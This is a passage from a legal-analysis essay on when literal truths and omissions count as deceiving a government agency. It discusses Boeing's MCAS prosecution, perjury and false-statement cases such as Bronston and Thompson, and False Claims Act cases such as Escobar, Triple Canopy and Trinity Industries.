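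### The meetings Klein missed

O'Connor gave his own opinion of Klein five months later. Families of people killed in the crashes wanted legal recognition as victims of Boeing's crime, and O'Connor held hearings on whether the conspiracy had caused the deaths. On 26 August 2022 the families called an airline captain as an expert, who testified that the AEG would have required at least Level D simulator training if it had known the truth. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, read out Klein's trial testimony to support her.

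Judge O'Connor interrupted. "I found her to lack credibility," he said of Klein, according to the transcript from the United States District Court (2022). She had missed meetings her role required her to attend and had done badly under cross-examination. He added that "in true government fashion" the FAA had promoted her. When Cassell suggested that the prosecutors might not have prepared her properly, O'Connor said he would assume she had testified honestly but still found she lacked credibility. He seems to have considered her unreliable without accusing her of lying.

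Boeing later gave a stronger account of O'Connor's remarks. In an August 2024 court filing, Boeing (2024) wrote that one basis for the judge's finding was that Klein had been invited to "the very meetings" where Boeing staff briefed the FAA on the full scope of MCAS, and chose not to attend. In the August 2022 exchange that Boeing cited, O'Connor said only that Klein had missed meetings. Cassell said what the meetings were about, and he attributed that claim to Forkner's lawyers. Boeing's description may still be accurate, because it also cited about a dozen pages of the trial transcript, and O'Connor had sat through that testimony.

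If Boeing's description is right, the missed meetings are its strongest evidence on either view, because it had offered the truth to the deciding official herself as well as to her colleagues in another office. It would also be odd for a company to invite an official to a briefing on what it was conspiring to hide from her. Boeing's account fits the prosecutors' own conclusion that the misconduct was not pervasive at the company.

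It helps Forkner less, because if he knew about the expansion and knew that Klein didn't, her absence from a meeting didn't entitle him to mislead her afterwards. The case against him depended on what he knew, and her absence is not evidence of that.

The families also didn't need Klein's testimony to argue materiality. Cassell pointed out that Boeing had already agreed in a statement of facts that it had deceived the AEG, and O'Connor accepted that the agreed facts "are what they are". The captain had formed her opinion before she read Klein's testimony, and in 2020 the FAA did require simulator training before the MAX could return to service. But that decision came after two crashes, so it is weaker evidence of what the AEG would have done in 2017. Cassell complained that the Justice Department was inconsistent, because it had relied on Klein's answer in Forkner's trial and then challenged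 the families' witness by asking how anyone could know what the FAA would have done.

### An admission that no trial tested

The hearings led to the closest thing to a judicial finding against Boeing. On 21 October 2022 O'Connor, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, ruled that the conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" more than a dozen relatives and representatives of the dead, who therefore counted as crime victims. He took the offence from Boeing's 2021 agreement and considered what harm had followed from it. He did not examine whether there had been a conspiracy. The families had to show only that the harm was more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. Boeing says it has never admitted, and does not believe, that the conduct in the charge caused the crashes, although it accepts that the design of MCAS contributed to them.

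Boeing came closer to a conviction in 2024. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to build an adequate anti-fraud programme, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The families called the plea agreement a sweetheart deal.

Boeing replied to them that the case against it was weak, though it was still offering to plead guilty. It pointed to Forkner's acquittal and the judge's opinion of Klein. It said that at trial it could challenge the use of its 2021 admissions as evidence, and that a conviction cannot rest on an uncorroborated confession. Boeing had an interest in making the case look weak, because that made the deal look fair. But the government's lawyer had made a similar concession in May 2022, telling the court that the government's position had not improved since it filed the charge and that Forkner's trial had involved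 almost all of the same evidence.

O'Connor rejected the plea agreement on 5 December 2024. The two sides then concluded the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) on 29 May 2025. Boeing again accepted the statement of facts as true and admitted that the conduct it described broke the law on conspiracy to defraud the United States. It promised never to contradict the statement in public. The agreement again named the AEG as the body that Boeing had deceived. It set the criminal penalty at $487.2 million, half of which Boeing had already paid, and required another $444.5 million for the families and at least $455 million of spending on compliance and safety.

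In return, the department asked the court to drop the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing. O'Connor granted the request on 6 November 2025. He disputed the government's claim that the deal served the public interest, but said earlier cases prevented him from blocking a dismissal for that reason alone, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

The families appealed and lost. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had made any challenge to the 2021 agreement moot. It also held that the department had not violated the families' right to be consulted about the 2025 agreement, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review whether the dismissal was a good idea. On 22 May the court refused to rehear the case and issued an amended opinion, which took final effect on 18 June. The U.S. Department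 of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* (2026), an official chronology updated on 24 July, lists nothing later.

Boeing's admission was never tested at trial. It is still substantial evidence, because Boeing made it twice with experienced lawyers and paid heavily each time. But each time Boeing was also paying to avoid a trial, and the only person prosecutors charged was acquitted. No court had to decide whether the engineers' knowledge would have been a defence to a charge of deceiving the AEG.

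### Whose knowledge counts as the government's?

American courts have addressed this question mostly in cases under the False Claims Act, which lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. Companies argue that officials who knew about a breach and kept paying cannot have thought it material. They also argue that they lacked scienter, because a company that knows officials are aware of what it is doing is not knowingly cheating them.

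The Supreme Court made the first argument important in *Escobar* but did not say who counts as "the Government", as Inside Government Contracts' *Whose Knowledge Counts* (2020) pointed out. Several appeals courts have since considered what regulators knew as well as what the paying agency knew. This goes further than treating one agency as a single body, because it can combine the knowledge of two agencies.

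*United States ex rel. Bibby v. Mortgage Investors Corporation* (2021) shows that one office's knowledge may do little to settle whether the regulator was deceived. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guarantees refinancing loans for veterans' homes and limits the fees lenders can charge them. Two mortgage brokers alleged that a lender had charged veterans for attorneys' fees, which the VA's rules forbid. The lender allegedly hid these fees by combining them with permitted title fees on one line of the closing statement, then certified to the VA that it had charged nothing improper.

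According to World Services Group, nobody disputed that the VA knew of the allegations by 2006 and had actual knowledge of violations by 2009 through its own audits. The VA kept honouring the guarantees, and a trial judge concluded that no reasonable jury could find the false certificates material.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision. Wilson (2021), in *United States ex rel. Bibby v. Mortg. Investors Corp*, explained that the lender sold its loans to other investors, and that the law required the VA to honour the guarantees once those investors held the loans. The VA's only remedy was against the original lender. Its continued payments were therefore weak evidence of what it thought of the fees. The court looked instead at the VA's "pattern of behavior as a whole" (quoted in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Eleventh Circuit Broadens Materiality Analysis for Some Cases*), including its more frequent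 audits, and left materiality for a trial.

Arnold & Porter's *Did the Eleventh Circuit Just Find a Narrow "Wrinkle" in Escobar* (2021) objected that the VA could have refused the lender new guarantees, expelled it from the programme or fined it, but did none of these. This is a good objection for loans the VA guaranteed after its audits found the violations. It is weaker for earlier loans, because the VA could no longer withdraw those guarantees by the time it had actual knowledge.

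*Bibby* does not settle which of the two views is right, since it concerned one agency that admittedly knew. But its reasoning suggests a test for an agency with several offices. Before treating an official's knowledge as an excuse, a court should ask what the official could have done with that knowledge. The VA could not refuse to pay an investor, and the FAA's flight-test staff similarly could not set pilot training.

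A Third Circuit case, *United States ex rel. Spay v. CVS Caremark* (2017), took a narrower approach to scienter. The trial judge had dismissed claims under Medicare's prescription-drug programme because the government knew what the company was doing. Judge McKee disagreed with that use of government knowledge, but the company still won because the court found that its misstatements were not material to the decision to pay. Officials' knowledge may therefore fail to show that a company acted innocently, even where the company has a good defence on materiality.

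Taxpayers Against Fraud (2017), a brief supporting the whistleblower, had asked the court for something close to the deciding-office view. It proposed four conditions for a company that relies on government knowledge: the company disclosed all the relevant information, the relevant official knew of the conduct, that official approved it, and the company knew what the government knew at the time the company made its claim.

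An advocate proposed these four conditions in a dispute about payments, but they work well as questions about a regulator. Boeing would fail them on the facts it admitted. The AEG did not know about the expansion, so it could not have approved leaving the expanded system out of its report, and Boeing's two pilots knew that the AEG was still relying on the old description. A court might not adopt all four conditions. WilmerHale's *Escobar at Ten* concluded that the outcome of a False Claims Act case still often depends on which part of the country it is heard in.

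The missed meetings are harder to fit under the second condition. If Boeing invited Klein to a full briefing and she didn't attend, she was still unaware, so Boeing would fail that condition through no fault of its own. A fairer condition would require a company to give the deciding official a real chance to learn the fact and to do nothing afterwards to mislead her. Boeing may have given Klein that chance, but it admits that it also asked her office to delete MCAS for a reason that no longer held.

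## When is literal truth a defence?

Arguing that its requests to delete MCAS were literally true would have helped Boeing little against the charge it faced, conspiracy to defraud the United States, which covers dishonest interference with an agency's work. But some American laws punish only false statements, so a speaker who chooses his words carefully can mislead an official on purpose without breaking them.

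### A question about Swiss banks

Samuel Bronston made films in Europe through a company he alone owned. In 1962 it had 37 bank accounts in five countries. The company sought an arrangement with its creditors in June 1964, and two years later a creditor's lawyer questioned Bronston under oath about its assets. The lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and Bronston said, "No, sir." The lawyer then asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

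Both answers were true. But Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, until June 1964, and had written cheques on it totalling more than $180,000. By mentioning the company's account, he implied that he had never had one of his own. A jury convicted him of perjury. A divided appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a half-truth given deliberately in place of a proper answer could be "a lie by negative implication".

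In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the perjury statute applies to a witness who states something "which he does not believe to be true", and Bronston believed everything he had stated. Burger accepted that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably have heard a denial, and that Bronston may have planned his answers to evade the question. But the statute does not make it a crime to imply something false.

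Burger thought the lawyer could have solved the problem with one more question. Honest witnesses also give answers that don't address the question, because they are nervous or have misunderstood it. They might be afraid to testify if a jury could later guess what they meant to imply. The Justice Department's *Perjury Cases*, an archived guide for federal prosecutors, therefore explains that the jury considers whether the witness believed his answer, not whether he meant to mislead.

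Two of Burger's footnotes limit the decision. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a person who enters a store 50 times in a day but says five when asked how many. Burger doubted that this answer was even "technically true", because the truth of an answer depends on the question. Bronston did not commit perjury because he changed the subject instead of answering. A witness who answers the question but understates the number may still commit perjury.

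Burger defended this odd result by arguing that a change of subject should alert the questioner. He acknowledged in a further footnote that it may also mislead the questioner. A listener who wonders why a competent witness mentioned the company may conclude that the witness is denying having a personal account, which is the kind of inference Grice described.

The other limit concerns fraud. Burger quoted the drafters of a model criminal code, who explained that fraud law goes further than perjury law in punishing false impressions created with true statements because the speaker himself "selects and arranges the representations". In a courtroom, the lawyers and the judge largely control how much a witness discloses. A company writing its own application to a regulator has much more control over its disclosures than Bronston had.

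### Three loans and one number

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) dealt with statements to a government agency outside a courtroom. Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, had borrowed $110,000 from a bank in 2011, $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014. The bank failed in 2017, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) became responsible for collecting its loans. The company handling the loans for the FDIC invoiced Thompson for $269,120.58, the $219,000 he had borrowed plus interest.

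Thompson phoned the company in February 2018 and said he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from". He accepted that he had borrowed money and owed it, but said, "I think it was $110,000." He agreed that he was disputing the balance. Six days later he spoke to two FDIC contractors. According to their notes, he said he had borrowed $110,000 for "home improvement". He eventually settled the debt for $219,000.

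Thompson had borrowed $110,000, as he said, but he had also borrowed another $109,000. A jury convicted him under section 1014 of the federal criminal code, which prohibits "knowingly" making "any false statement" to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that he had implied he owed no more than $110,000. It upheld the conviction without deciding whether his statements were false, because its earlier cases treated misleading statements as enough. The Sixth Circuit had taken the opposite view in 2013.

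All nine justices sided with Thompson on the meaning of the statute. Chief Justice Roberts started by noting that a misleading statement can be true. The government had agreed at the hearing that a doctor could mislead a patient by truthfully saying "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of those patients had died. A law against false statements therefore does not cover a statement that is misleading but true.

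Roberts found support in the many other laws that prohibit "false or misleading" statements. The words "or misleading" would be redundant if "false" already covered misleading statements. Congress assembled section 1014 in 1948 from 13 older provisions. None of them used the word "misleading", although Congress had used it in several other laws of the same period.

Roberts also relied on two of the Court's earlier decisions about section 1014. In one, the Court held that a man who deposited bad cheques had not made a false statement, because a cheque is not an assertion. The dissenting justice had warned that this reasoning "would apply equally to material omissions", and Roberts agreed that it would.

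The other decision held that section 1014 has no materiality requirement, because the text doesn't mention one. Together with *Thompson*, this has the strange result that a person can violate the section by telling the FDIC something false about a minor matter to influence a loan decision, but not by saying something true that misleads the agency about the most important fact in the file. Roberts interpreted the words Congress had chosen and did not argue that they drew the line in the best place.

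### When context makes a true sentence false

According to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript, Thompson's lawyer said that a false statement is untrue "when compared to the objective facts", while whether a statement is misleading depends on how a reasonable hearer understands it.

The separation is imperfect, because how a hearer understands a statement also helps determine whether it is false. Thompson conceded this, accepting that his answer would have been false in context if someone had asked him whether he had borrowed $269,000.

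In a separate opinion, Justice Alito gave the example of a girl who has eaten all 12 cookies on a plate. Her mother sees the empty plate and asks whether she ate them all, and the girl answers, "I ate three." This is literally true, since she ate three and then nine more, but in context she is telling her mother that she ate only three, which is false. Alito saw no clear line between statements that are false in context and statements that merely mislead, so he thought a judge would be wrong to tell jurors that they must acquit if they find a statement misleading.

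On this approach some half-truths are false statements, so *Thompson* protects fewer speakers than it first seems to. The daughter, like the shopper in *Bronston*, answered the question she was asked but gave too low a number. Thompson's first phone call looks closer to her answer than to Bronston's, since he offered one amount while disputing another. In his favour, nobody had asked him for the total, and he said "I think". The second call is worse for him because his lawyers never claimed that "home improvement" was true (the money had gone into a law firm), and the jury found that he had made all the statements charged in that count.

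The Supreme Court left it to the Seventh Circuit to decide whether a reasonable jury could find the statements false, and its formal judgment, *Patrick D. Thompson v. United States* (2025), sent the case back on 22 April 2025. Justice Jackson thought there was little left to do but affirm, because the trial judge had told the jurors to convict only if the statements were false, and they had convicted. *Thompson v. United States* (2026), a student note from the University of Alabama's law school, reports no ruling since. Thompson had served his four-month prison sentence before the Supreme Court ruled, according to the ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren't illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says*. His separate convictions for filing false tax returns were not part of the appeal.

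### Laws that punish concealment

Congress can also make concealment itself a crime. Section 1001, the general law against lying to the federal government, prohibits false statements in one clause and covering up a material fact by a trick, scheme or device in another. A person charged under the second clause cannot defend himself just by showing that everything he said was true.

*United States v. Safavian* (2008) shows that he may have a different defence. David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. In 2002 he asked the agency's ethics office whether he could accept a seat on a private jet for a golf trip to Scotland. He wrote that his host was a lobbyist who had no business before the agency, which the ethics office would naturally have taken to mean that the host wanted nothing from the agency. In fact, the host, Jack Abramoff,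 had been asking Safavian for help with two properties that the agency controlled.

A jury convicted Safavian of concealing his help to Abramoff, among other offences. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out the concealment convictions because no law had clearly required him to disclose it. The court rejected the government's argument that once he had chosen to ask for advice, he had to give all the relevant facts. Asking for ethics advice was voluntary. An employee who left something out lost the protection the advice would have given him, but the ethics rules did not make the omission a crime. The judges also noted that lawyers routinely advise clients to answer officials truthfully and volunteer nothing.

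The government's argument resembled Cardozo's point about the seller in *Junius*, who could not fairly stop halfway once he had begun to list the streets. A court can hold a seller to that rule when he tries to enforce a contract, but the Washington court would not send someone to prison for breaking it unless he had a specific duty that he could have known about beforehand.

The literal truth of Safavian's words remained in dispute. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the other convictions because the first judge should have let an expert explain what people in government contracting mean by having "business" with an agency. A second jury convicted him later that year.

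The Seventh Circuit has since refused a defendant's request to apply *Thompson*, because his charge came under the clause that expressly covers concealment. The defendant, Anthony Sabaini, had left out an unauthorised drug transaction involving a man whom Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, was considering using as a confidential informant. According to Casemine's *United States v. Sabaini*, a commentary on the decision of 10 December 2025, the court found enough evidence that the omission was material, knowing and wilful. The prosecutors' choice of clause can therefore matter a great deal to someone who has left a fact out of what he tells an agency.

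Safavian had made a statement but had no duty to add to it. In *Macquarie*, the 2024 securities case about the cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, the investor argued that the company had a duty to report the cap and was liable for not doing so, even if its silence did not make any statement misleading. That was not enough under the anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), which does not cover pure omissions.

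The Court compared that rule with section 11 of the Securities Act, which applies to the registration statements that companies file before selling shares to the public. Section 11 also covers leaving out a fact that the law requires them to contain. Congress could therefore prohibit pure omissions when it wanted to, and the Court declined to add those words to a rule that lacked them. Securities regulators could still enforce the reporting requirement itself. Roberts reasoned the same way about "misleading" a year later.

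### Four wordings compared

The table shows what each wording usually covers. Other parts of a law can change the result, for example by defining a term or adding a separate offence of concealment.

| Wording | Lie | Half-truth | Pure omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | Yes | Only if context makes the statement itself untrue | No |
| "False or misleading" | Yes | Yes | No, unless the law also covers leaving out required facts |
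| "False or fraudulent" | Yes | Usually, because fraud can consist of misleadingly selected truths | Usually not, unless the speaker had a duty to disclose |
| "Complete and accurate" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rule called for the missing fact |

"False or fraudulent" is the hardest of the four to apply. The False Claims Act uses this wording, and in *Escobar* the Supreme Court gave "fraudulent" its common-law meaning, which includes half-truths. The false-statement clause of section 1001 also contains the word "fraudulent", but the law in *Thompson* has only "false". A lawyer could reasonably argue that the extra word makes *Thompson* irrelevant to section 1001, although courts have often allowed literal truth as a defence under that clause too.

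A rule that requires a submission to be "complete and accurate" makes it mostly unnecessary to argue about what the submission implied. The regulator has to show only that the missing fact belonged in the document, not what an official would have inferred from its absence.

### Could the official have asked?

One reason to read criminal laws narrowly is fair notice, since people should be able to tell in advance what is a crime. The Alabama *Thompson v. United States* note praises the decision for respecting the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, though Roberts did not mention the rule. The note also warns that the government's reading would probably have made criminals of people who left out a single fact or misled the FDIC by accident. The fear about accidents is exaggerated, because section 1014 applies only to someone who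 speaks knowingly and in order to influence the agency.

The fair-notice argument is stronger in *Safavian*. A person who approaches an agency may know hundreds of facts about his situation, and he can't easily predict which of them a jury will later think he should have disclosed. Fair notice is less of a concern if he deliberately misled an official, but a jury has to judge whether he did so from what he left unsaid.

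Burger's other reason was that the questioner can follow up. Bronston's questioner realistically could have, because he was already asking about Swiss accounts and the answer plainly hadn't addressed his question. He could have repeated the question with the word "personal" in it. The FDIC was also well placed to follow up. It had the loan records and had billed Thompson for the full amount, so his phone calls could not hide the other two loans for long.

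The AEG was in a much weaker position when Boeing asked it to delete MCAS. An official could easily have asked whether the system still worked only in wind-up turns, but would have needed some reason to think it had changed. Boeing gave no hint of this in its request. The request wasn't a reply to a question, so officials had no mismatch between question and answer to notice, and Boeing justified it with a reason the AEG already knew and had accepted.

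The argument is even weaker when the people hiding a fact can also influence the questions. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit heard an appeal involving ComEd, an Illinois electricity company. Its former chief executive and a lobbyist had been convicted over $1.3 million paid to allies of a powerful state politician over eight years, through subcontracts with lobbyists. According to IPM Newsroom's *7th Circuit orders release, new trial for two 'ComEd Four' defendants*, the lobbyist's lawyer cited *Thompson* and argued that nobody could falsify a record by omitting information "that was neither asked for nor expected". Witnesses had testified that the company's internal documents had no place to list subcontractors. Judge Kolar replied that this was "the roadmap for corruption".

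The Seventh Circuit (2026) overturned the convictions in June because the jury might have relied on bribery charges that were no longer valid. The argument about omissions did not get the two defendants acquitted, because the court found "more than sufficient evidence" that they had falsified records, according to Shaw Local's *Federal appeals court says retrial is on the table for ComEd CEO* (2026). In August prosecutors had still not decided whether to retry them, according to CBS News' *Possible ComEd 4 retrial up in the air* (2026). The case concerned a company's own records, not statements to an agency, but a regulator that lets companies design their own reports would face the problem Kolar described.

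Regulators have safeguards that a lawyer examining a witness may lack. They can write the forms, demand documents and require a named person to sign. Before publishing its report, the AEG could have asked Boeing whether anything about MCAS had changed since the June 2015 briefing. It could have asked this without suspecting a change, and anyone at Boeing who knew about the redesign and answered no would have been lying under any of the four wordings.

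## When does an omission make a claim for payment false?

Officials who pay the government's bills have fewer chances to ask questions than the AEG had. They receive too many to query each one, so they mostly pay based on a service code, a quantity and a price. A supplier who has broken the rules can collect the full amount without writing anything untrue.

The main American law against this is the False Claims Act. Congress passed it in 1863, after investigations found that Civil War contractors had billed for worthless or nonexistent goods. A company that breaks it owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private whistleblowers who bring these cases, called relators, keep part of the proceeds. Government contractors call them bounty hunters, according to Mann's *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud*.

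A supplier may deliver what the government ordered and bill the right price, but break one of the rules that came with the contract. Everything on the bill is true. But under the theory of implied certification, the supplier certifies by sending the bill that it met the conditions of payment, so the claim is false if it conceals a breach of those conditions.

By 2015 the federal appeals courts disagreed about this theory. The Seventh Circuit rejected it and required an express falsehood. The Second Circuit accepted it only for rules the government had expressly labelled conditions of payment, while the appeals court in Washington, D.C., did not require a label. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, treated every claim as an implicit statement that the biller had met the programme's requirements. The Supreme Court (2016) took up *Escobar*, an appeal from the First Circuit, to settle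 the disagreement.

### The clinic in Lawrence

Yarushka Rivera was a teenager on Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme that pays for health care for poor and disabled people. For five years she received counselling at Arbour Counseling Services in Lawrence, Massachusetts, a clinic owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health Services. In May 2009 she reacted badly to a drug someone at the clinic had prescribed for bipolar disorder, and had a seizure. She had another in October and died, aged 17.

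A counsellor at the clinic then told Yarushka's mother, Carmen Correa, and her stepfather, Julio Escobar, that few of its staff were licensed to provide mental health counselling. Of the five people who had treated Yarushka, only one had the proper licence. The woman who diagnosed her had called herself a psychologist with a doctorate, but her degree came from an unaccredited internet college, and the state had rejected her licence application. The supposed psychiatrist who prescribed the drug was a nurse who wasn't authorised to prescribe without supervision. About 23 unlicensed employees had been counselling patients and prescribing drugs unsupervised.

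A Massachusetts investigation found that the clinic had broken more than a dozen Medicaid rules. Yarushka's parents sued under the False Claims Act in 2011, and the federal government chose not to join them. These facts come from the parents' complaint, which the courts had to take as true when deciding whether the case could go ahead.

The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for services such as individual therapy and family therapy. Its claims also included identification numbers for the staff who provided those services, and each number corresponded to a job title. One person who treated Yarushka had registered as a clinical social worker without the credentials for the job.

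The parents and the government argued that every bill implies that the sender is legally entitled to payment. Universal Health replied that a bill makes no representations, so the clinic had merely stayed silent and had no special duty to speak. Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, did not choose between these positions because the clinic's claims did "more than merely demand payment". They described specific services and the kinds of professional who had provided them. Anyone told that a social worker at a Massachusetts clinic had counselled a teenager would probably conclude that the social worker was qualified and trained to treat children, as the state's rules required.

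The official paying the bill makes an assumption about what was left out, just as the buyer did in *Junius*, which Thomas cited. His other example was a man who applied for a college teaching job with a résumé that listed his earlier jobs and then "retirement", which he had spent in prison for a $12 million bank fraud. Thomas also rejected Universal Health's argument that a partial disclosure is fraudulent only if it starts by revealing something unfavourable, because a résumé that lists only favourable facts can still mislead by omitting unfavourable ones.

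Registering as a clinical social worker without the credentials looks like a plain lie rather than a half-truth, and the clinic passed it on to Medicaid in its claims. The service codes are a better example of a half-truth, because a counselling session can take place exactly as billed and still be one Medicaid would have refused to pay for.

### Can a bare invoice be a half-truth?

The Court held that implied certification can support liability "at least" where two conditions hold:

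- The claim makes specific representations about the goods or services, and does not merely request payment.
- The supplier does not disclose that it broke a material requirement, and this silence turns those representations into misleading half-truths.

It left open whether a claim that only asks for money could also be false.

The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, soon had to decide how specific a representation must be. In June 2009 the government hired the security company Triple Canopy to guard the Al Asad Airbase in Iraq. The company brought in 332 Ugandan guards under 18 American supervisors, according to the law firm Proskauer. The contract required guards to pass a US Army marksmanship course. A relator, Omar Badr, alleged that the Ugandans could not pass it and that the company falsified their scorecards. The company then invoiced the government every month for the full price.

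Triple Canopy's invoices listed only the number of guards and the hours they had worked, and the contract did not require the company to certify anything when it sent them. The company argued that the invoices therefore contained nothing like the clinic's service codes. In *United States ex rel. Badr v. Triple Canopy, Inc.* (2017), Judge Shedd found this reading of *Escobar* too narrow. He reasoned that the invoices were half-truths because an official who saw an invoice for guards would assume that they met the contract's basic requirements. He added in a footnote that his court had already answered the question the Supreme Court left open. In the court's view, a company makes a false claim if it requests payment under a contract while withholding its breach of a material requirement, whatever the invoice describes.

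Lee, Cooper and Homer (2017), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court on Triple Canopy's behalf to review the decision, but the Court dismissed the petition that October without ruling on the question. The Ninth Circuit took the stricter view in *Rose v. Stephens Institute* (2018) because it considered itself bound to require both of *Escobar*'s conditions.

The disagreement may affect fewer cases than it seems. Almost every invoice names what the supplier is charging for, and if "guards" and a number of hours are specific enough, most invoices will meet the stricter courts' test too. The Fourth Circuit's broader rule would then matter mainly for a bill that gave only a sum and a contract number. An official could still infer compliance from such a bill, since nobody expects a supplier to ask for money it isn't owed. But the inference would cover every rule in the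 contract equally, so the court would have to rely on materiality to separate serious breaches from trivial ones.

### What makes a breach material?

Suppliers to the US government may have to follow thousands of rules. Universal Health wanted the Court to limit liability to those the government had expressly labelled conditions of payment, so that companies would know which ones to worry about. Thomas thought this could backfire, because the government might respond by labelling every rule a condition of payment.

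The government wanted any breach to count as material if the company knew that the government could lawfully refuse to pay because of it. At the hearing, its lawyer accepted that this test would cover a contractor whose health-care contract required American-made staplers and who used foreign ones without saying so. The contractor would violate the Act even if the government routinely paid such contractors despite knowing about the staplers. The Court also rejected this test. It said that materiality depends on how the misstatement would affect, or did affect, what the recipient does, and it described several kinds of evidence.

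| Evidence | Effect on materiality |
|---|---|
| The government labelled the requirement a condition of payment | Relevant, but not decisive |
| The government could have refused to pay | Not enough by itself |
| The breach was minor or insubstantial | Rules out materiality |
| The company knows that the government consistently refuses to pay over this kind of breach | Supports materiality |
| The government paid the particular claim in full with actual knowledge of the breach | Very strong evidence against materiality |
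| The government regularly pays such claims in full with actual knowledge of the breaches, and has signalled no change | Strong evidence against materiality |

The government's past payments count for so much because they can help show what an official would have done if the supplier had told the truth. If the official already knew the truth and paid, the court has most or all of the evidence it needs on that point. Payments by an official who did not know the truth do not help the supplier.

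In *US ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services* (2016), the First Circuit applied this guidance and again ruled for Yarushka's parents, letting their case proceed. The court gave three reasons, according to Constantine Cannon's *First Circuit Weighs in on Supreme Court's Materiality Standard in Escobar Remand*. The parents had adequately alleged that the clinic had to follow the rules to be paid. The rules on licences and supervision were central to what Medicaid was buying. And nothing in the case file indicated that Medicaid had paid the claims knowing about the breaches.

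In *Triple Canopy*, Shedd reasoned first from common sense that the government would care whether guards at a base in a war zone could shoot straight. He also pointed to the falsified scorecards, because a company has little reason to forge a record that it thinks nobody cares about. After the allegations came out, the government did not renew the contract and joined the lawsuit. Joining the lawsuit is weaker evidence than not renewing the contract, because the Justice Department's lawyers decide whether to sue, and they may not share the priorities of the officials who hire the guards.

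### The guardrail that stayed on the road

The government's response supported the opposite conclusion in *Joshua Harman v. Trinity Industries, Inc., et al* (Judge Higginbotham, 2017), a case about the ET-Plus, a device for the ends of highway guardrails. In a head-on crash, the ET-Plus flattens the rail and pushes it away from the car so that the rail doesn't spear the people inside. Engineers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute designed the device and Trinity Industries manufactured it. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) accepted it in 2000, which allowed states to claim federal money for installing it.

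In 2005 Trinity narrowed a channel in the device from five inches to four. A manager had estimated that this would save $2 a unit, or about $50,000 a year, and had written in an email that the company could probably do it "with no announcement". The email also suggested that the change might improve the device. That year the institute crash-tested the ET-Plus with a taller guardrail and wrote a report, which Trinity sent to the FHWA. The report discussed the changes made for the taller rail but not the narrower channel. Trinity said it had given the institute a drawing of the new part to include and that the institute had left it out by mistake.

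A reader could easily have taken the report's account of the changes as complete, so the omission resembles the missing street in *Junius*. It is less clear whether Trinity had to report the change, because the FHWA's testing guidelines let engineers judge whether a design change required a new test.

Joshua Harman had bought guardrail parts from Trinity and later competed with it, until his own companies failed. He collected and measured used ET-Plus units, and presented his findings to the FHWA in January 2012. He sued under the False Claims Act that March. In a memorandum issued on 17 June 2014, the FHWA accepted that Trinity had left out the change inadvertently and that the 2005 crash test had used the narrower channel. It also wrote that the ET-Plus had been eligible for federal money since September 2005.

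A Texas jury found for Harman anyway in October 2014 and put the government's loss at $175 million. The judge tripled that figure, added penalties for 16,771 false claims, and entered judgment for $663,360,750. The FHWA ordered independent crash tests, which the device passed, and inspectors checked more than a thousand installed units to confirm that the tests had used the same design.

In September 2017 the Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment. Higginbotham doubted that Trinity had made a false statement or acted knowingly, but he decided the case on materiality alone. The FHWA had kept paying after it learned about the change, and had said explicitly that the product still qualified.

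Harman argued that Trinity had obtained the 2014 memorandum by fraud because it had not told the FHWA about five failed crash tests or the other design changes he alleged. The court found that the failed tests involved an experimental version that Trinity never sold. The FHWA already knew about the design changes because Harman had shown them to the agency. Materiality depended on what the agency knew when it wrote the memorandum, "no matter the source".

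Harman had therefore given the agency the knowledge that defeated his case. If a relator warns the agency before suing, it may act on the warning, but it may also say that it doesn't object.

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning applies when an agency was mistaken about a fact but finds, on learning the truth, that it would have made the same decision. It would be a poor argument for a company whose regulator changed its decision as soon as it found out. The ruling also does not mean that the crash-test report was complete, or that the FHWA understood the device correctly between 2005 and 2012.

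### When one agency approves and another pays

The FHWA both approved the guardrail and reimbursed the states. But for drugs and medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what can go on the market, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays for much of what doctors then use. A relator who says a manufacturer deceived the FDA has to explain how the deception made a claim to CMS false.

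The relator in *D'Agostino v. ev3* was a former sales representative for ev3, whose product Onyx blocks blood vessels. The FDA approved Onyx in July 2005 on the advice of an expert panel. According to the First Circuit's 2016 opinion, several panel members called their recommendation a "cautious approval", and others warned that they would advise the FDA to rescind approval if the manufacturer did not monitor cases carefully. D'Agostino alleged that the manufacturer had obtained the approval by fraud.

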